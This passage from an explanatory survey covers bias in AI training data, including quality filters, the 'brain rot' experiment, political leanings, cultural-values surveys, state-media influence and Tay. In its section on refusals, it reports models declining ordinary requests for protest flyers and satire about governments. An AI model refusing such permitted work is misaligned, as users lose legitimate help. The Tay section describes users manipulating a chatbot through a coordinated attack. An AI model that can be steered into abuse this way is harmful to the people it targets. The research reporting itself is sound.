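These figures are counts of people mentioned in texts, while the school newspaper study was about the people who write them. A filter could keep many articles about women and still discard most articles by women.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist accounted for 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the study and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also often disagreed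 with each other, so two different judges might have produced a different figure.

Today the selector may be a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, a language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce those ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed another model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, between 5% and 7% of pages passed the usual threshold only after the rewrite. So style still affects which pages are selected, much as it did with the GPT-3 filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how filters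 that compare pages to Wikipedia also tend to drop minority dialects and languages with little text online.

Some filters still rely partly on crowd votes. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a classifier whose examples of good text include answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the developers took the answer with the most karma, a score based on user votes. The other examples came from a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this classifier therefore scores text mainly by its resemblance to question-and-answer writing, whereas older filters relied on encyclopedias and books. A few thousand votes on an explanation of magnets could thus influence which pages on unrelated subjects a model learns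 from.

Quality filters may become less important. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models, trained for long enough, eventually reached a lower loss on unfiltered web text than on any filtered version. If developers respond by filtering less, influence will shift from the people who design filters to the people who write the most. The experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether models trained on less filtered text would be more biased.

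### The "brain rot" experiment

WebText used votes as a sign of quality. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on popular posts could make a model worse. "Brain rot" is slang for the harm that too much trivial online content supposedly does to people.

The researchers drew on a million public Twitter/X posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no engagement. Under the content definition, an OpenAI model labelled posts as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims or clickbait. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

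For each definition, the junk and control sets both contained 1.22 million tokens of text. Four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, received further next-word training on one set or the other, followed by the same brief training in following instructions. The control group matters because further training on almost anything can change how a model behaves.

The researchers also varied the proportion of junk posts by mixing them with control posts. These are the results for one model, Llama 3 8B, under the engagement definition. The risk score measures how far the model complies with harmful requests, and the personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. All scores run from 0 to 100.

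| Training posts | Reasoning accuracy | Risk score | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.2 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 33.5 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 21.8 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 |

Reasoning got worse with each increase in the share of junk, which is good evidence that the junk was responsible. The other results are less clear. The risk score jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then levelled off. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts alone, so about half of the total increase came from those posts. When junk was defined by content, the effects were generally smaller, and the risk score was almost the same with no junk (83.8) as with only junk (84.4).

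The engagement definition also treats posts as junk when they are both popular and short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with one criterion at a time. Popularity alone lowered reasoning accuracy by 16.6 points compared with the control, and shortness alone lowered it by 10. Shortness raised the risk score by 28.6 points, while popularity raised it by only 6.4. Popular posts therefore seem to be bad for reasoning, but most of the damage to safety came from short ones.

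These tests measured broader harms, not bias about groups, and the researchers limit their conclusions to Twitter/X and the models they studied. As with the partisan posts described earlier, the tweets came late in training, so the experiment may overstate their effect. But it suggests that a post's popularity matters separately from its content. Engagement was only weakly related to whether a post counted as junk under the content definition, so choosing posts by engagement gives a model different material from choosing them by content.

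### Is curated data less political?

Ceron and colleagues, whose study linked the political positions in training data to those of models, found that curated data was less balanced than a crowd's writing. In the pretraining sets they sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In two curated post-training sets for Olmo 3, an open language model, the ratio was 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the comparisons between answers.

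The post-training sets contained less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. About 2.5% of post-training documents took a political side, less than half the share in pretraining. The example answers took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the study's eight policy issues, including welfare and migration.

Training on the example answers seems to have made little difference to how closely the model matched its data, raising the correlation only from 0.91 to 0.96. Different methods of selecting pretraining text also had little effect on which way the documents leaned, though they changed how strongly the documents leaned on some issues, such as economic policy.

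In a test on news articles, the models that labelled the documents identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the study reports. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets found an imbalance in the same direction in three of the pretraining sets. The comparison between pretraining and post-training is less certain, because the researchers had both kinds of data only for Olmo 3.

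An imbalance in the number of documents is not the same as bias. A training set with equal numbers would still not be neutral if, for example, the documents on one side were less accurate. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal numbers, and they consider true political neutrality impossible.

### Time, records and responsibility

A curated training set changes only when someone revises it, while crowd data keeps changing as people write more. Each copy of the web also mixes text from many years. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, one such copy, dated from 2011 to 2019, and that a small share dated from up to 20 years before the snapshot. Some of the text had no human author. The largest single source was Google's patent website, where more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those patents were probably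 machine translated.

Researchers have developed good habits of recording where data assembled for a specific task came from and what it is for. Dodge and colleagues found that developers rarely do this for web-scale text, partly because nobody knows who wrote most of it. Developers do know which filters they used, but many no longer disclose them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filtering only vaguely. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how their developers filtered harmful content from the pretraining data.

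Without such records, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a bias. It would be unreasonable to blame a Reddit user who upvoted a funny link for what GPT-2 later wrote, since the user had no idea the vote would help choose training data. But OpenAI chose to rely on Reddit and set the threshold at three karma, and it could have done otherwise. Ceron and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require developers to document their pretraining data in more detail and explain their curation choices.

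## Whose knowledge and values does the data carry?

Researchers can find out whose values a model has learned by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered and seeing whose answers are closest to the model's. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. Its 2017–2022 wave covers 66 countries.

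### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Survey questions have different scales, so researchers first have to make the answers comparable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised answer = (answer − lowest option) ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

This invented example uses three questions like those in the survey. Each country's figure is the average of its people's answers.

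| Question | Model | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How important is God in your life? (1 to 10) | 4 → 0.33 | 9.1 → 0.90 | 3.7 → 0.30 |
| How happy are you? (1 very, 4 not at all) | 2 → 0.33 | 1.6 → 0.20 | 1.9 → 0.30 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 → 1.00 | 2.8 → 0.20 | 8.2 → 0.80 |

A common measure is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. If m stands for the model's normalised answers and c for the country's, then

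distance = √[(m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + (m₃ − c₃)²]

The model is 0.99 away from Country A and 0.21 from Country B. Other studies add up the absolute differences instead, which would give 1.50 and 0.27. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) does this with a different questionnaire, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's, which uses 24 questions to score six dimensions such as individualism.

Many studies first reduce the answers to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values (security first) to "self-expression". *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind it: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, views on homosexuality and on abortion, national pride, post-materialism, and an index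 of how much people value autonomy. A statistical procedure finds two weighted combinations of these indicators that capture as much as possible of the variation in the answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) then converts the two scores, PC₁ and PC₂, into map coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

A model's ten answers go through the same calculation, which places the model on the map as if it were another country. Its distance from Sweden or Egypt is the straight-line distance between their points. The weights are a choice, and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses equal weights so that any gap between people and models comes from their answers and not from the scoring.

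These distances all use national averages, which hide disagreement. If half a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that answers 5 will look close to a country where nobody shares its view. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore compares models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full spread of each country's answers to 101 questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with individual respondents to a European survey. It also cites the political scientists Alemán and Woods, who warn that World Values Survey scores may not be comparable across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. If they are right, a model's distance from Sweden is more meaningful than its distance from Egypt.

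### Results by country

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which drew its questions from the World Values Survey, found that models aligned adequately with public opinion in only a few countries and poorly in most.

Such results mix up two things that a model can acquire from text: knowledge of what people in a country tend to think, and a tendency to give certain answers when no country is mentioned. A model might correctly predict that most people in Country A call God very important, yet rate God's importance at 4 out of 10 when no country is mentioned.

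The evidence on the first ability is mixed but fairly encouraging. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had models represent different countries on Hofstede's dimensions and found that the answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. This can make a model look better than it is, because a country whose real values are close to the global average will seem well represented even if the model has no information about it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (September 2026) reports that models capture how national values differ from place to place but are unreliable about how they have changed. The two studies used different surveys and scoring, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

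*The Culture Within* (2026) examined the numbers that models use internally to represent 43 countries, instead of giving the models questionnaires. Countries with similar representations inside a model tended to give similar answers in the World Values Survey. Differences between the representations correlated with differences in the survey answers at least as strongly as geographical distance did (0.25). Neighbouring countries tend to be alike on both measures, so some of the match could reflect geography. Even so, this is evidence that text gives models some knowledge of many societies' values.

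The default answers seem to come from a narrower group. The best-known result is from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2023), which placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the cultural map and found them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Other early work, including *Which Humans?* by Atari and colleagues, described the same tilt as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The title of *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* applies the label to models from a Chinese company, so the tilt may not depend on a developer's nationality.

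Tao and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer as a person from a given country. With the later GPT versions, this brought the answers closer to people's actual answers for 71% to 81% of countries, according to the summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). A one-sentence prompt can't teach a model what Jordanians think, so the models must have already learned much of this without using it by default. The default answers probably partly reflect the amount of English on the web, the filters described in the previous section, and the people who rate answers in post-training.

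### Results by language

The language of the prompt also changes a model's answers. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that each model they tested was fairly consistent within one language but could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. They also found that values varied more between larger and smaller versions of one model than between different models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that changing the language can significantly steer a model towards the opinions of particular countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found that prompting in a culture's own language usually brought a model's answers closer to that culture's values.

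*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) found that what a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. Across 16 languages, these shifts did not detectably follow the values that speakers of each language report in the World Values Survey. The researchers also found no match they could distinguish from chance with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a real link, as the researchers acknowledge. But we can't assume that text in a language passes on the values of the people who speak it, or that a model prompted in Turkish will express Turkish values.

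### How much depends on the wording?

Khan and colleagues argue that the results of such surveys may depend more on the questionnaire than on the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then changed details that should not matter, such as whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with words. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

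A less direct test gave similar results. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which version they preferred. Some cultural preferences were much less stable than others. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but shifted the preference on attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015.

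They also tested whether a model can stand in for a given country. Even with prompts that a program had optimised for the purpose, the average distance between models and countries was 1.94 times the average distance between countries. With a simpler prompt, it was 6.14 times. You would therefore predict a country's answers better from another country's than from those of a model prompted to imitate it. Part of this gap may arise because a national average usually falls between the answer options, while a model has to choose one. A single Brazilian's answers would also be some way from the Brazilian average for the same reason.

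Khan and colleagues' last experiment revisited a well-known claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test forced the model to choose between saving people from two countries. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed the option, the ranking of countries returned. The study that found Mississippi to be the "laziest" state also used forced choices. Such rankings don't show how a model would answer if it could decline to choose, but I would not conclude that they are meaningless, since post-training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer while leaving the association in place.

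Three of the findings above hold up reasonably well against this criticism. *The Culture Within* examined the models' internal numbers, so its finding does not depend on question format. The evidence for an effect of prompt language comes from comparing a model with itself in the same format, though translation always changes the wording a little. The Western tilt has appeared with different questionnaires and models, so its direction is probably right, but Tao and colleagues warned that it might depend on their English prompts and specific phrasing. Exact distances and the ranking of individual countries are much less reliable. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance.

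### Chinese state media in web text

If the answers change with the language, the text in each language is worth examining. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for Chinese. They argue that governments that control the media also influence AI models, including models from companies they have no power over, because developers collect the text that those media produce.

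The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained about 530,000 articles from 2012 to 2022, printed in both Party and commercial newspapers, that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

The researchers then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two assistants read sample pairs that scored just above it. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95%.

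About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair, because it counts state text wherever someone copied it but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state media text was still 12 times as common.

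Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of this material. Most of the matches shared only some passages with a state article, often alongside other content.

#### Memorised phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest almost exactly. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

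A model is unlikely to guess ten words in a row, so these phrases were probably in its training data. The test can't show whether they appeared there in a party newspaper or on someone's blog.

#### Further training of Llama 2

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on Chinese documents. They chose it partly because its earlier training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, covering similar topics and the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They used up to 64,000 documents for each version, then gave all three the same English-language training in following instructions.

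Models trained on one of three sets of Chinese documents answered 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a version trained without the documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, but the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

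Both kinds of news were in Chinese, covered similar events and came from state-controlled media, so the extra effect probably comes from the scripting. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. Answers in English changed a little too.

Like the partisan posts and the "brain rot" tweets, the new text came last in pretraining, when it has the most influence. The researchers say they don't know how closely this resembles the way commercial models are trained, and they treat the result as a plausible mechanism.

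#### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from this text, they should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could judge them without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions on other subjects.

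With a language model as judge, the share for China rose from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was thus larger in the more capable models. The pattern also held for questions that people typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A chatbot's answers can differ subtly between languages. In an example the Associated Press reported in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy.

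#### Thirty-seven other countries

People who write in Chinese might describe China more favorably than people who write in English even if the state did not control the media. To separate the effects of patriotism and media control, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in its main language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

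The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. Where the press was freest, using the local language made little difference or made the answers more critical. Patriotism alone would not explain this unless people in countries with a controlled press are also more patriotic. The result held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and it did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages.

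This is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The researchers accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and base their case on how well media control explains all six results together. They also note that they could identify only part of the text that the state writes or influences, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an identical one that never saw such text. I find the case strong for Chinese, where there is evidence for each step from the newspaper to the model's answer, and weaker for the other countries, where the researchers did not examine the training text.

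#### Newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the work on newer ones and put the results on a companion website, *Model Audit*. It covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that GPT-5.5 also shows the relationship with press freedom.

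In the newer tests, unlike the originals, the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. This removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-media phrases, but only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, which could explain some of the increase.

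DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap between its Chinese and English answers, with the Chinese answer more favourable 59% of the time. But its English answers already praised China's political system, and in a direct comparison it was the most pro-China model in both languages. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has the same slant in both languages rather than that it is neutral.

### When an institution writes the crowd's text

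Waight and colleagues show that an institution may have written part of the collective social data that seems to record what a society thinks. Suppose a ministry sends out one script, 300 newspapers print it, and bloggers and local offices copy paragraphs from it. The training data of a model trained on these pages then contains the same view hundreds of times, on sites that appear independent. Next-word prediction does not distinguish these copies from the writing of hundreds of people who reached the same opinion on their own.

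Censorship has a similar effect, because deleted criticism never reaches the training set. In the earlier town forum example, a few frequent posters outweighed a silent majority, but here the majority may not be free to post. This could also help explain why *Clash of Languages* found no clear link between a language's effect on a model and its speakers' values, since surveys record what people tell an interviewer and a web crawl records only what somebody published and nobody removed. The study did not test this idea.

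Economics adds to the imbalance because state media can afford to give their articles away, while many independent newspapers charge readers. Some newspapers, such as The New York Times, are also suing to keep AI companies from using their work without payment. The easiest text to collect is therefore more likely to come from a government.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way as propaganda does, though most people would welcome that influence. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence AI models, but they expect some to try now that the effect is known.

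### Refusals to criticise governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published two months after the Nature paper, found that models treat governments differently even when all the questions are in English. The study comes from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the board tested ten models from six companies, asking them, among other things, to make a protest flyer and write a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five rarely or never do (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

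On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. The models differed widely, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
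| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Fortune (2026) covered this study and the Nature paper together, and wrote that the censorship problem "goes beyond training data". But the board looked only at the models' answers, and says it cannot determine whether the cause is training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or some combination.

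Training data alone does not seem to explain the refusals in the table. Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on much of the same web text, yet one refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. Developers teach models to refuse mainly in post-training, since ordinary web text contains few examples of a writer turning down a request.

A written company policy does not explain the pattern well either. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying it could not make one about any political leader, but it produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places, and Anthropic has no obvious reason to protect Taiwan's president from satire. The board notes that the reasons models give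 for refusing are not reliable evidence of the cause. A refusal that mentions Thai law therefore does not show that Anthropic, Google or anyone else decided to enforce it.

The most likely explanation combines the two stages. In post-training, a model learns to be careful with requests that might endanger someone. It has also learned from its pretraining text that protest is dangerous in some countries and that Taiwan is a sensitive subject. The opinions the models gave fit this account. The models were less likely to say that restrictive governments deserve support than that permissive ones do, but also less likely to say there are good reasons to protest against them. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive countries. This looks more like caution than admiration, so it is probably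 a different effect from the one Waight and colleagues found.

DeepSeek is an exception. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions on Chinese authorities were favourable, and pressure on the company is a more plausible cause because it operates under Chinese regulation.

The board chose only ten places, so the estimate is imprecise. The odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. Testing open models before and after post-training would help separate the causes. If a model wrote milder flyers about Xi than about Trump before post-training, the training text would be at least partly responsible.

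## How does bias appear after a system is released?

A system can be fair when it is released and become biased later. This is emergent bias in the strict sense, as when the airline ranking became unfair after foreign carriers joined. Sometimes the system stays the same while society changes or new people start using it. In other cases, the system keeps learning from its users or reads what they post while it is running.

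A released system can pick up bias through further training, which changes its parameters, or through user ratings, which change what that training rewards. It can also pick up bias without any training, from text added to its input. This text includes the instructions in the system prompt and retrieved context, such as earlier posts in a thread, which software often adds before the model answers. How the bias entered affects the repair, because a company can delete an instruction in minutes but has to withdraw or retrain a model that has learned from bad ratings.

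### Value lock

People's attitudes keep changing after a language model's training ends, but the model's parameters stay fixed. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "value lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will preserve "older, less-inclusive understandings" of the world.

As Black Lives Matter, the movement against racism and police violence, grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings, which connected deaths that had once seemed separate. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have missed those articles and the connections between them.

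Value lock can make a model unfair to a group as well as out of date. Bender and colleagues note that the #MeToo movement changed what many people consider sexually inappropriate behaviour, and that men and women judge online harassment differently. If a company still screened workplace messages with a model that had learned the older standard, the model would let through messages that many women now consider harassment, and women would suffer most of the harm.

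In 2021, Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. Companies now update their models frequently. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But these updates consisted of new post-training, and in the small models described earlier, post-training left stereotypes largely in place.

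Training a new model from scratch doesn't fully solve the problem either, because most of the available text is old. Suppose that writers called some way of life shameful in 80% of the sentences that mentioned it through 2020, and in only 20% from 2021 on. If a developer trains a model on equal amounts of text from each year from 2013 to 2022, the average in that text is 68%, more than three times the current rate. If the developer trains a new model three years later and adds the text from those years, the average is still 57%. Real models can pick up clues about when a text was written, so their answers need not match the average, but the old attitude is still common in the text they learn from.

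New text also doesn't fully reflect new attitudes. Bender and colleagues warn that a movement with little media coverage may barely appear in the data. News outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and cover dramatic or violent ones, usually critically. A model trained on recent text could therefore still misrepresent what protesters wanted.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers now deliberately create an extreme form of value lock by training models from scratch on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose knowledge stops in 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest such model when it was released, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Its makers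 warn that Talkie reflects the culture and values of those texts and can offend users.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) provides the clearest sign that a model's associations depend on the period of its text. It compared a model of Victorian English with a modern one by mapping fifty words connected with nineteenth-century ideas of civilisation and empire, placing words close together if the model represented them similarly. In the Victorian model, "progress" was near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". The modern model arranged the words very differently. The choice of words made some imperial neighbours likely, so the contrast between the two models is more informative than the Victorian map alone.

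*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) prompted two models of pre-1918 Polish with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population report and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, within three lines, only 82,000 in the whole province. When the prompt was "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the first prompt names a topic that Polish newspapers of the time often treated with hostility. The samples show that a user can draw out the prejudice, but not how often it would appear unprompted.

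The researchers chose not to suppress such text, because historians need a faithful record of how people wrote. If a publisher used the same model to write school materials, the same output would be unfair to Jewish pupils, even though the model had not changed.

People who talk to a historical model notice a difference in values. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the US and UK guess how either Talkie, the historical model, or GPT-5.5 would judge various situations. One situation, adapted from a 1936 opinion poll, was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Before and after the task, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among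 those who used GPT-5.5.

Yakura and colleagues caution that Talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed, since the surviving printed record is partial and uneven. They also point out that the two models differ in style and ability as well as in the age of their text. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design but recent web pages as its training text, and compared the two on language, arithmetic and knowledge. Giving this pair the same moral questions may be a better comparison, and would help show how much of a model's outlook comes from its text.

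Modern material can influence even these models. Talkie learned some facts about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations because its filters missed some later material. Its makers also used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such influence by restricting the answers in their post-training data to words found in historical documents.

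### Users with other values

A system can also become biased when it reaches people whose values its designers did not consider. The early GPT models gave default answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but people use ChatGPT almost everywhere. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit all of them.

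Such a mismatch is often undesirable but not unfair. If someone asks how to settle a family argument and the advice assumes that adult children make their own decisions, they can ignore it. The mismatch becomes unfair when the model's preferences determine who gets something. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applications, and the model ranks letters that stress personal achievement higher. Applicants from cultures where people play down their success would lose out for a reason that has little to do with the job.

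We don't know how often this happens. In Khan and colleagues' test with application letters, some cultural preferences changed considerably with the question's format. An employer who uses one fixed format could still disadvantage the same applicants every time. If the format varied, the errors might be too erratic to count as bias under the 1996 definition, though they would harm the people affected.

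### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company's XiaoIce chatbot already had about 40 million users in China, and Microsoft wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture, according to its *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Tay's developers had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the system. They expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it.

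Microsoft told visitors to the website for its chatbot Tay that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within 24 hours of its release, Tay was posting racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability it had overlooked.

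Microsoft's account of Tay, often cited as a machine that learned prejudice from the public, does not explain what the vulnerability was or make clear how users' messages influenced its posts. Tay first parroted offensive remarks and later generated its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A program can parrot remarks just by copying text from the conversation into its reply. Tay may have generated the later posts because further training on users' messages had changed the model, or because it was using recent messages as context.

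If Tay did learn from its users, its problem was worse than the one in the town forum example, where the frequent posters had to compete with 900 other people. A chatbot that has been public for only a few hours has few other conversations to offset an organised campaign.

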